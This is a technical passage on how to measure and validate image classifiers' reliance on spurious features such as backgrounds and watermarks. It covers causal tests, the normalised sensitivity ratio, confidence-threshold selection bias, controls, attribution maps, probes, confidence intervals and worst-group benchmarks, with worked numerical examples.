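One can also test a network's internal representation, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the output. Seo, Lee and Han (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, estimate the conditional mutual information between this representation and the irrelevant feature. On Waterbirds, they compared ordinary training with group DRO, a method designed to raise worst-group accuracy, and with a penalty on their own measure:

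| Training | Information about the background | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.482 | 52.3% |
| Group DRO | 0.376 | 72.4% |
| Ordinary, with penalty | 0.107 | 72.2% |

The last two networks have almost the same worst-group accuracy, but the first network's representation contains far more information about the background. Seo and colleagues suggest that group DRO may adjust the last layer instead of removing the background from the representation. In their separate test on CelebA, retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 19 points. The last layer doesn't have to use all the information in the representation, so a measure of what predictions depend on should be based on the output. The internal measure is more useful to someone who plans to retrain the last layer for another task.

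Reimers and colleagues also tested an object-recognition network on 80 kinds of everyday object. Its developers had randomly mirrored the training pictures, so whether an object was on the left or the right should not have mattered. They found that the network depended on left-right position for one kind of object, and on whether the object was in the top or bottom half for 25. In another experiment, they found no evidence that a network used two markings that distinguish two species of sparrow. They conclude that the markings are not relevant to the network, but their 120 photographs were too few to rule out a modest dependence.

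### What conditioning on the label leaves confounded

Among examples with the same label, the irrelevant feature can be correlated with other differences. In Waterbirds, the background is unrelated to anything about the bird except its type, but in real photographs, birds over water may be further from the camera. Suppose a classifier ignores the background and recognises 95% of nearby waterbirds but only 60% of distant ones. If 70% of the waterbirds over water are distant, compared with 20% of those over land, the classifier recognises 70.5% of waterbirds over water and 88% of those over land. This 17.5-point gap looks like reliance on the background but is entirely due to distance.

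To fix this, the evaluator can also record the distance and compare birds with the same label at the same distance, but this works only if the evaluator thinks of every such feature. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, used an algorithm that can sometimes detect that such a feature has not been recorded. They generated 5,000 pictures containing bars, circles and rectangles, and trained a network to predict a response that depended only on vertical bars and circles. Circles and horizontal bars made rectangles more likely, so rectangles were associated with the response without affecting it. They then left circles out of the recorded features.

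The algorithm still concluded that rectangles did not affect the network's output and that the two had an unrecorded common cause. The horizontal bars make this inference possible. If rectangles affected the output, horizontal bars would be associated with it too, because they make rectangles more likely. But horizontal bars are not associated with the output after controlling for vertical bars. The method needs a third feature like the horizontal bars. It also assumes that independence in the data reflects a missing causal link rather than two effects that cancel out.

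More generally, a classifier can pass a test of independence and still respond strongly to the feature, because opposite effects on different inputs can cancel out. An example from Fawkes and Evans with two binary variables shows how. Suppose a classifier answers "waterbird" for half the birds over water and half the birds over land. The recorded data would be the same whether the classifier ignored the background completely or switching from land to water changed every prediction, from "landbird" to "waterbird" for half the birds and from "waterbird" to "landbird" for the other half.

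If the shares are less even, the range is narrower. The shape classifier in the table of counts recognises 90% of waterbirds on either background. Even if the birds on the two backgrounds are alike in every other respect, these figures are compatible with any flip rate from 0% to 20%. The rate reaches 20% if the 10% of birds it misses over water and the 10% it would miss over land do not overlap. Veitch and colleagues add that the classifier's response to feature values absent from the data, such as a background of snow, cannot be determined from the data.

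Adding more features to the comparison also makes the statistics harder. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* that conditioning on a few discrete labels is straightforward, because one can run an ordinary test within each label. With a continuous variable such as distance, hardly any two examples have the same value, so the test has to assume that nearby values behave alike. In their example, two quantities both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third and are otherwise unrelated. Anyone who does not know to look at that decimal place will find them strongly dependent, even after conditioning on the third quantity.

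Shah and Peters proved earlier that if a test keeps its false alarm rate below 5% for every continuous distribution, it cannot detect any real dependence more than 5% of the time. Practical tests therefore have to assume something about the data. He et al. traced the frequent false alarms of one widely used family of tests to errors in estimating how each tested quantity varies with the one held fixed.

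### Comparing several environments

A different approach uses data from several environments, such as hospitals. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose the normalised sensitivity ratio, which sorts the features of an already trained predictor into causal and spurious ones. It rests on the idea that equipment and local habits differ between hospitals, while the real causes of the outcome are distributed in the same way everywhere. The calculation has four steps:

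1. Choose one environment as the reference.
2. In another environment $e$, replace each example's value of feature $j$ with values drawn from the reference environment, and leave the other features alone. Average the absolute change in the output over all examples and draws, and call the result $D_j(e)$.
3. Repeat this for every other environment except the reference.
4. Divide the variance of these averages by the square of their mean:

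$$\mathrm{NSR}_j = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_e\big[D_j(e)\big]}{\operatorname{Mean}_e\big[D_j(e)\big]^2}$$

Statisticians call this the squared coefficient of variation. The second step changes the input, but only by replacing one recorded number with another drawn from the reference environment. The method therefore suits tabular data better than photographs.

Vlontzos and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the ratio is zero for every causal feature and positive for every spurious one. The theorem concerns a linear predictor of a numerical outcome, and its conditions are strict:

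- The outcome is a linear function of the causal features plus noise, and this function is the same in every environment.
- The causal features follow the same normal distribution in every environment.
- Each spurious feature is a linear function of the causal ones, plus noise, plus a shift that depends on the environment. In any one environment, all spurious features shift by the same amount.
- There are at least three environments, and the others are not all equally far from the reference.
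- The predictor gives every feature a weight other than zero, and every causal feature varies.

An example with invented numbers shows how the ratio works. Hospital A is the reference, and B, C and D are the other environments. A predictor uses a blood-test result, which is causal, and a scanner reading, which is spurious. The reading is 0 for every patient at A, 1 at B, 2 at C and 3 at D. The test results have the same distribution everywhere, and two random patients differ by 1.2 on average. In a linear predictor, the average change is the feature's weight multiplied by the average difference from the reference:

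| Feature and weight | B | C | D | Mean | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Scanner reading, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.0067 | 0.17 |
| Scanner reading, 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The predictors in the last two rows have identical ratios, although one depends ten times as much on the scanner as the other. The weight appears squared in both the variance and the squared mean, so it cancels. Vlontzos and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the ratio can flag a spurious feature even if its weight is small. However, the ratio doesn't measure how much the predictor uses that feature. For a linear predictor, one could calculate the ratio from the hospitals' records without running the predictor. The column of means does measure reliance, so anyone who reports the ratio should report the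 mean beside it.

The ratio fails in several situations:

- With only two environments, there is only one average, and its variance is zero.
- If the shifts are 1 and −1 from the reference, both averages are the same and the ratio is zero for spurious features too. (Invariant risk minimisation, a training method, can detect the spurious feature in this case.)
- If the shifts are small compared with the variation within each environment, halving them divides the ratio by about 16.
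- If a causal feature also shifts, for example because one hospital has older patients, its ratio is positive and it looks spurious.

Vlontzos and colleagues confirmed most of this on synthetic data. With at least five environments and large enough shifts, the ratio separated causal from spurious features perfectly in all 30 runs. With three environments and shifts of 0, 1 and −1, its AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.58, depending on the size of the shifts. Changing the −1 to −0.4 raised the AUROC to 1.

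Results on real data were much weaker. In records of bicycle hire, eight features counted as causal, such as temperature and hour of the day, and four as proxies, such as month and year. For the best versions of the method, six of the seven features ranked most likely to be causal were causal. Seven features chosen at random would include between four and five causal ones on average. The AUROCs of these versions were 0.66 and 0.69. The data also violate a condition of the theorem, since temperature, a causal feature, differed by 6 to 9 °C between environments. On wine data, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.63, which is close to guessing.

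### Restricting the comparison to confident predictions

If an evaluator estimates confident reliance from recorded data by discarding the unconfident predictions and running the same tests on the rest, the selection can create a dependence that was not there before. *W as the Edge of a Wedge* (2024) illustrates the problem with a college that admits students for either academic or athletic excellence. Among its students, the two are strongly negatively correlated even if they are unrelated in the population, because a student who lacks one must have the other. Statisticians call a common effect like admission a collider, and economists call the resulting error a form of sample selection bias, according to *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024).

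Confidence can be a collider too, because it may depend on both the bird and the background. Take the example with two features again, but let the background match the label only 80% of the time. The Bayes-optimal classifier now always follows the bird's shape, and the background affects only its confidence, which is 0.97 when the two features agree and 0.69 when they differ. For 1,000 waterbirds and a threshold of 0.9, the counts are:

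| Background | All waterbirds | Predicted "waterbird" | Confident predictions | Confident and "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 800 | 720 (90%) | 720 | 720 (100%) |
| Land | 200 | 180 (90%) | 20 | 0 (0%) |

The predicted class is independent of the background among all waterbirds, but the background appears to determine it completely among the confident predictions. This happens because a prediction passes the threshold only when shape and background agree, so the only waterbirds on land that pass are those whose shape looks like a landbird's.

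Restricting a test to confident predictions can also hide reliance. All 720 confident "waterbird" predictions in the table are for birds over water, and they all have the same confidence. A test restricted to them would find no dependence on the background because it would have no other background to compare, even though switching the background would lower the confidence of each prediction by 0.28.

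As a safeguard, the evaluator can first test whether the full set of class probabilities, over all predictions, is independent of the feature within each label. If it is, it is also independent of the feature among the confident predictions with that label, because confidence is calculated from the probabilities. If it isn't, the evaluator can apply the confidence threshold to only one side of the comparison. In the example, this means comparing each confident prediction with all birds that have the same label and shape but the other background, whatever their confidence. The 720 waterbirds over water have a "waterbird" probability of 0.97, and the 180 with the same shape over land have a probability of 0.69. The difference of 0.28 equals the result of switching the background. This works only if the evaluator has recorded the bird's shape and everything else that affects the output and varies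 with the background.

The normalised sensitivity ratio has a similar problem. Suppose that blood-test results of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally common at every hospital, that a patient's risk score is the test result plus the scanner reading, and that a score of 5 or more counts as confident. With the readings from before, the confident predictions are for patients with a result of 4 at hospital B, 3 or 4 at C, and 2, 3 or 4 at D, so the selected patients' test results differ between hospitals. The average change for the blood test is 1.25 at every hospital when all patients are included, but 1.5 at B, 1.25 at C and 1.17 at D when only confident predictions are. Selection therefore raises the ratio for the blood test, a causal feature, from exactly 0 to 0.012.

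The averages from the second step do not have this problem, because they compare each input with an altered version of itself. For a classifier, one can average the change in the probability of the originally predicted class over confident inputs only. This is the confident reliance in that environment, with replacement values from the reference environment.

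## Checking that the estimate can be trusted

The true confident reliance of a classifier trained on ordinary photographs is unknown, but evaluators can test the method on cases where they already know the answer. The estimate should be large in a positive control, where the classifier certainly depends on the feature, and close to zero in a negative control, where it certainly does not. An estimate from a method that passes both tests can still be misleading if it is based on only 20 photographs or a single trained network.

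### Planting a cue

The usual positive control is to add an artificial cue to the training images of one class and train a classifier on them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They planted three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned a cue, they calculated its spurious score:

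$$P\big(\text{prediction with cue} = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction without cue} \neq j\big)$$

Here $j$ is the class whose training images contained the cue. The score is a kind of flip rate, the share of images not initially classified as $j$ that the network reclassifies as $j$ when the cue is added. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as dependent on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores for all cues and classes were below 0.1.

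An evaluator can paste a planted cue into an image or leave it out without changing anything else, and so can use the same images to measure how much the network's confident predictions truly depend on the cue. The evaluator can then estimate that dependence with the method intended for real features, such as edits by a generative model, and compare the two figures.

Testing with a single strong cue shows only whether a method can detect an extreme case. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a graded test, which adds a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of each class's training images, in steps of 10%, and trains a separate classifier at each of the 11 rates. The more a classifier's accuracy depended on the block, the less importance the paper's method assigned to the real content of the images, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. However, a correlation does not check the scale,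 because a method that always reported half the true reliance would still have a correlation of 1.

A positive control should also include a count of false alarms. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests a method for classifiers that take both an image and a text. The method flagged every case with a shortcut planted in the image and 73.8% of those with one planted in the text, and it raised no false alarms on inputs without shortcuts. But the test groups contained only 10 or 15 inputs each, and even with no false alarms among 25 inputs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 11%.

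### Attribution maps and cues that stand out

Many people look for shortcuts with attribution maps, which score each pixel by how much it supposedly contributed to the output. Adebayo and colleagues tested four ways of making them. They compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the hospital tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The table gives the results for images with the tag:

| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
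|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps mark the tag when the network uses it, but almost as strongly when the network ignores it. On the dog photographs, the simplest method matched the ideal map better for the network that ignored the tag. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the testers knew to look for it.

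Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers depended on a planted cue. Participants who weren't warned about such cues gave these classifiers a median rating of 3 with any of three types of explanation, and 4 with none. Among participants who were warned, only those given a concept-based explanation rejected these classifiers, with a median rating of 2. Concept-based explanations test a concept the user has to name in advance, so they can't reveal a cue that nobody suspects.

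In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) investigated why maps raise false alarms. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal, and the third had no watermark. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark as a shortcut, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it was equally common for both animals. The networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both test sets.

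Five attribution methods hardly distinguished between networks trained with an informative watermark and networks trained with a balanced one. Whether a test image had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the importance the methods gave to the watermark's area. The kind of training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which does not depend on the network. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels rather than bright ones had high values, the networks classified about as well as before. But two of the methods now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent.

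They found similar results with the lightness of whole pictures. The AUROC of a network trained on darkened animals and brightened vehicles fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness was no longer correlated with the label. Yet four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. All these results come from one standard type of network, with the methods at their default settings.

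The maps may be right about the balanced networks. As Clark and colleagues point out, a network may use a watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the image of the animal underneath, which is a real use of those pixels but not a shortcut. A map of absolute importance would mark the pixels as important in either case. A counterfactual edit can distinguish the two uses, because adding the watermark should push only the shortcut network towards "dog".

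Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, added cues, such as a bright pixel in the corner of one class's test images, only after training. Several common explanation methods then gave importance to the pixel, although the network had never seen it in training. This is a false alarm only if the pixel doesn't change the network's output, which is easy to check by running the network with and without it.

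Comparing several models on the same images removes part of the problem, because what stands out in the images is the same for all of them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance over a whole dataset, and tests whether the rankings differ between models. Maps can still suggest which features to test, but the estimate of confident reliance should come from changing the feature.

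Clark and colleagues also warn that an obvious planted cue can make a method look better than it is. A positive control should therefore include both an obvious cue and a faint one.

### A concept that should have no effect

Goyal and colleagues propose a negative control for edits made by a generative model. They attached a dummy concept to a random half of their coloured digits, regardless of the digit, and estimated its effect on the classifier in the usual way. The estimate was 0.003. In a matching positive control, they changed the digit itself and got 0.152. The highest possible score is 0.2, because the score averages the absolute change over ten classes and moving all the probability from one class to another gives $(1 + 1)/10$. Goyal and colleagues note that failing these tests suggests an estimate is substantially wrong, but passing them does not prove it correct.

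Confident reliance will rarely be exactly zero for a dummy concept, because absolute changes do not cancel out when averaged. If the editor's random imperfections move the probability up or down with a standard deviation of 0.02, the average signed change is about 0, but the average absolute change is about 0.016. An estimate of 0.02 for the background would then be barely larger than what noise alone produces. Subtracting 0.016 from every estimate would be a mistake, because the same noise does not inflate large effects. If the background really lowers each probability by 0.30, the noise makes some falls larger and others smaller, and the average stays at 0.30.

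The dummy edit should go through the same editor as the real one and alter about as much of the input. Recolouring a tiny patch can't be used to estimate the side effects of replacing a whole background.

Another kind of negative control changes the network instead of the feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar result for BERT with random parameters, where some activations correlated significantly with the sentiment of film reviews when the analysis didn't correct for multiple tests. It recommends running every analysis on such null models too.

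A network trained on the same birds with randomly assigned backgrounds is a better null model for confident reliance than a random network. A random network's output can depend on every pixel, background included, and it may seldom reach the confidence threshold. The evaluator can train 20 networks with randomly assigned backgrounds, and if the original network's confident reliance exceeds all of theirs, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. This tests whether the correlation in the training data increased the reliance, not whether the reliance is zero.

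### Probes that detect something else

Some researchers look for a concept inside the network by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's activations whether the concept is present. They then treat the direction the probe has learned as the concept. High accuracy seems to confirm that the probe has found the right direction.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show that a probe can be accurate while relying on features other than the concept it is meant to detect. For each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", they trained an ordinary probe, collected images without the concept that it wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to detect those images. The second probes never received a picture of the concept as a positive example, but they classified the original concepts with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary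 probes. The mean cosine similarity between the two kinds of probe was 0.62, where 1 means identical directions. A probe for "car" seemed to respond to roads and vegetation.

Part of this similarity comes from the design, because the ordinary probe selected the images for the other probe. Some of those images may also have contained things that look like the concept, such as a donkey for "horse", rather than a typical background. The 74% accuracy still shows that a good score is not enough to establish what a probe detects.

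*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use correlated features even when the concept alone gives perfect accuracy. Standard training favours a wide margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples, and a correlated feature can widen that margin.

A small invented example shows how. One activation measures water (positive) against land (negative), and another measures waterbird (+1) against landbird (−1). A probe for water is trained on four images:

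| Image | Water activation | Bird activation |
|---|---|---|
| Faint water, waterbird | 1 | 1 |
| Faint land, landbird | −1 | −1 |
| Clear water, landbird | 3 | −1 |
| Clear land, waterbird | −3 | 1 |

The water activation alone classifies all four backgrounds correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both activations equally also classifies them correctly, but its margin is 1.41, so training selects that probe.

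Suppose an evaluator erases the probe's direction from the activations to test whether the bird classifier uses the background. This sets both activations to zero for the two faint images. Even a classifier that used only the bird can then no longer label them, and the evaluator could mistake its loss of accuracy for reliance on water. Kumar and colleagues found similar damage in experiments. When they removed a concept from a classifier that did not use it, the resulting classifier either used the concept or was less accurate at its main task.

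### When two edit methods agree

If two ways of editing give different estimates, at least one is wrong or changes something besides the feature. Agreement is reassuring only if the two would fail in different ways. Goyal and colleagues estimated the effect of blonde hair on networks that classify faces as male or female. For a network trained on data where 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blonde, their encoder and decoder gave an effect of 0.513, and a separate image generator, StarGAN, gave 0.523. But the two figures could share an error, because both compare a real photograph with a generated one, and on the coloured bars that comparison gave only about half the true effect. Comparing two generated images instead gave 0.585.

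### Sampling error

A high threshold may leave few confident predictions in a small group. If 20 remain for waterbirds on land and a new background flips 10 of them, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.22$$

The flip rate could then be anything from 28% to 72%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 384 predictions.

The formula also fails when the observed rate is close to 0 or 1. If none of the 20 predictions flips, it gives a margin of zero, as if the true rate were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data. Even with 100 examples, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement, also did poorly on small samples. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or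 a simple Bayesian one. For 0 flips out of 20, both extend to about 16%.

Editing each photograph several times doesn't make up for having few photographs. Testing 20 birds on ten new backgrounds each gives 200 results, but the results for one bird tend to be similar. The evaluator should first average the results for each bird, then treat the 20 averages as the sample. The same applies to several X-rays of one patient.

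The best way to compare two classifiers is to run both on the same inputs and analyse the difference for each input. Suppose both are confident about the same 200 photographs, and new backgrounds flip 60 of classifier A's predictions and 44 of B's. An interval that treats the two sets of results as independent puts the difference between −0.6 and 16.6 percentage points, so it might be zero. But if 40 of the photographs flip for both classifiers, leaving 20 that flip only for A and 4 only for B, the paired interval is 3.3 to 12.7 points, which indicates that A relies more on the background. This comparison covers only photographs about which both classifiers are confident, so the evaluator should report the others separately.

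### Variation between trained networks

All these intervals describe one trained network. A claim about a training method or a dataset must also account for the random seed, which can determine what a network learns. Suppose five networks, trained the same way except for the seed, have confident reliances of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.31 and 0.42. Their mean is 0.22, but a standard 95% interval for the mean of such networks runs from 0.05 to 0.39, however many photographs the evaluator uses.

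With enough networks, one can use a bootstrap that resamples both networks and inputs. Each round draws a set of networks with replacement, then a set of inputs with replacement, and recalculates the average. The spread of these averages over thousands of rounds reflects variation from both sources. With only five networks, the bootstrap is unreliable, and it is better to report all five results.

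### Testing many features

Someone who tests 20 features that have no effect, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, but it misses many real effects.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the features declared significant. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

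$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

and declares the first $k$ features significant. For p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.20, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The procedure accepts the first four features, while Bonferroni accepts only the first.

*UNMASK* applies this procedure when searching for patterns associated with a label. A search over 200 patterns and three labels, for example, would involve 600 tests, and about 30 would pass at the 5% level by chance even if no pattern were associated with any label.

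Trying many thresholds creates the same problem. An evaluator who calculates confident reliance at ten values of $\tau$ and reports only the most striking result has in effect run ten tests. Fixing the threshold in advance or showing the whole curve avoids this.

The table lists common warning signs, with a likely cause and a next step for each:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
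| The estimate for a planted cue is too low | The edit is too weak, or traces of the generator hide part of the effect | Compare with the exact edit, then try comparing two generated versions |
| A dummy concept has an effect | The editor changes something else or leaves traces | Pass inputs through the editor without changing the feature, and use these versions as the baseline |
| Estimates differ between edit methods | The edits differ in strength, or one of them changes another feature | Inspect the inputs where the estimates differ most, and test both methods on a planted cue |
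| The result depends on $\tau$ | Each threshold selects a different mix of inputs, or few inputs remain | Plot the whole curve with intervals and each group's coverage, and mark the threshold used in deployment |
| A map highlights a feature, but changing it has no effect | The feature stands out in the image | Rely on the edit if it passes its own controls |
| Networks trained in the same way give very different results | The random seed affects which features they learn | Train more networks and report each result |

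## How the measure relates to research on spurious correlations

Most research on spurious correlations reports accuracy by group and does not measure how a classifier's output changes when a feature changes. According to the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), the most common metric is worst-group accuracy. Researchers also report the mean of the group accuracies, the gap between worst-group and average accuracy, and the accuracy on examples where the correlation points to the wrong label.

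The survey states that worst-group accuracy will be high if a model does not exploit spurious features. This is true only if the groups are equally difficult in every other respect, so low worst-group accuracy does not on its own prove that a model relies on spurious features.

Suppose classifier A ignores backgrounds, and someone tests it on photographs in which bushes partly hide the waterbirds on land. Classifier B is tested on photographs with a clear view of every bird, but it goes by the background for 35% of waterbirds. With invented numbers, the results could be:

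| Bird | Background | Accuracy of A and of B | Flip rate of A | Flip rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Landbird | Water | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Waterbird | Land | 60% | 0% | 35% |
| Waterbird | Water | 95% | 0% | 35% |

Both classifiers have a worst-group accuracy of 60%, which is 26 points below their average accuracy if the groups are the same size. Only the flip rate distinguishes them. B relies on the background just as much in the last row, where its accuracy is 95% because the background matches the correct label.

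A classifier can also have perfect worst-group accuracy and still show confident reliance, because group accuracy does not measure changes in confidence. Suppose a classifier identifies every bird correctly, with a confidence of 0.99 when the background matches the bird and 0.65 when it does not. Its worst-group accuracy is perfect, but its confident reliance at a threshold of 0.9 is 0.34. On harder photographs, where the bird provides less evidence, the same dependence on the background could change the classifier's predictions.

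Group accuracy is still useful evidence. In *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), networks trained to classify coloured digits had much lower worst-group accuracy when their internal representations carried a lot of information about colour. The colours in such experiments are added artificially, so there is little reason for one group to be harder to classify than another.

### Two spuriousness scores

Some papers combine group accuracies into a spuriousness score, but they use the same name for different formulas. Kumar and colleagues compare the classifier $f$ with a "clean" one that does not use the irrelevant feature:

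$$\psi(f) = \left| 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_f(\text{minority groups})}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(\text{minority groups})} \right|$$

The minority groups are those where the correlation fails, here landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The clean classifier is trained on examples that all have the same value of the irrelevant feature, so there is no correlation to learn.

This comparison can account for groups that are hard to classify. A and B both have 77.5% accuracy on the minority groups. If a clean classifier's accuracy on the hidden birds is also 77.5%, A's score is 0. On the clear photographs, a clean classifier might reach 95%, which would give B a score of 0.18. Kumar and colleagues also used synthetic text in which the irrelevant feature was sentence length. They could edit this feature directly, and their score had a correlation of 0.83 with the resulting change in probability.

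The score depends on how good the clean classifier is. One trained only on land backgrounds may do badly on water backgrounds because its training data had none, which would make $f$ look better than it is. The absolute value is also a problem, because a classifier that is more accurate than the clean one gets a positive score too.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, compare the accuracy on a class $c$ with and without an attribute $a$:

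$$\gamma(a, c) = \tanh \left| \ln \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(c \text{ with } a)}{\mathrm{Acc}(c \text{ without } a)} \right|$$

The hyperbolic tangent keeps the score between 0 and 1. For waterbirds and water, the accuracies of 95% and 60% give both A and B a score of 0.43, although A does not use the background.

Zheng and colleagues calculate the score on the training data, where it can miss even extreme reliance on an attribute. A network that has memorised its training set classifies every training image correctly, so every score is zero. They also set the score to zero if the attribute appears in all or none of a class's images, because an attribute that is always present may be part of the object. This rule is sensible for finding candidate attributes automatically from image captions, which is their purpose. But it also gives a score of zero to a background that appears behind every waterbird,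 even though using that background would help a classifier fit the training data.

### When the worst group fails for other reasons

Classifier A has a counterpart in published benchmarks. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) examined how far spurious correlations explain each benchmark's difficulty. They trained one network normally and another with more weight on examples from small groups, which makes the correlation less useful. To compute their statistic $K$, they divided the likelihood of the worst group's correct labels under the reweighted network by their likelihood under the ordinary one, then took the logarithm. A high $K$ means the correlation accounts for much of the difficulty.

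| Benchmark | $K$ | Worst-group accuracy with the best training method |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 87.8% |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 75.1% |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 87.0% |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 78.2% |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 37.8% |

NICO++, which contains objects photographed in different settings, has by far the lowest worst-group accuracy and also the lowest $K$. Its worst group seems difficult mainly for reasons other than a spurious correlation. $K$ is also low for Dollar Street, which contains photographs of household objects from around the world, although image classifiers are known to do worse on photographs from homes outside Western countries.

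$K$ can be low even when the ordinary network relies on a spurious feature, because the reweighted network may rely on it too. However, when Bell and colleagues tested $K$ on altered versions of Waterbirds, it changed as intended, rising when they strengthened the correlation and falling when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

Differences between benchmarks affect which training methods look best. In earlier published results, the method with the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was second worst on NICO++. A method can therefore rank first by worst-group accuracy without being the best at reducing reliance on irrelevant features.

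### A reproducibility study with very small groups

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested detection and correction methods under conditions that are common in medicine, with little data and a strong correlation. They used five image tasks:

- **Squares:** is a small red square dark or bright? The irrelevant feature is the brightness of the background.
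- **Smiling:** is the person smiling? The irrelevant feature is the opacity of a watermark.
- **Blond:** is the person blond? The irrelevant feature is gender.
- **Camelyon17:** does the tissue contain breast cancer? The irrelevant feature is a tint that differs between two hospitals.
- **Follicles:** is an ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? The irrelevant feature is its size.

The first four tasks used 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, the irrelevant feature matched the label in 98% of each class. In the asymmetric versions, it was strongly unbalanced in only one class. Each minority group had 8 training images and 2 validation images.

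The uncorrected network for symmetric Squares correctly classified 97.5% of the validation images and 100% of every group in the training set, but its worst-group accuracy on a balanced test set was 1.8%. Zheng and colleagues' score would be zero for this network. Two brightness values largely define each image in Squares, so Delzer and Bender could also measure reliance directly. They drew images with every combination of the two values, plotted the network's output, and found that the prediction depended almost entirely on the background.

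They then applied five correction methods. DFR retrains the last layer on balanced data, Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high loss, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC suppress a direction in the network's activations, and CFKD adds edited images to the training set. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test images, in percent:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
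|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
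| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

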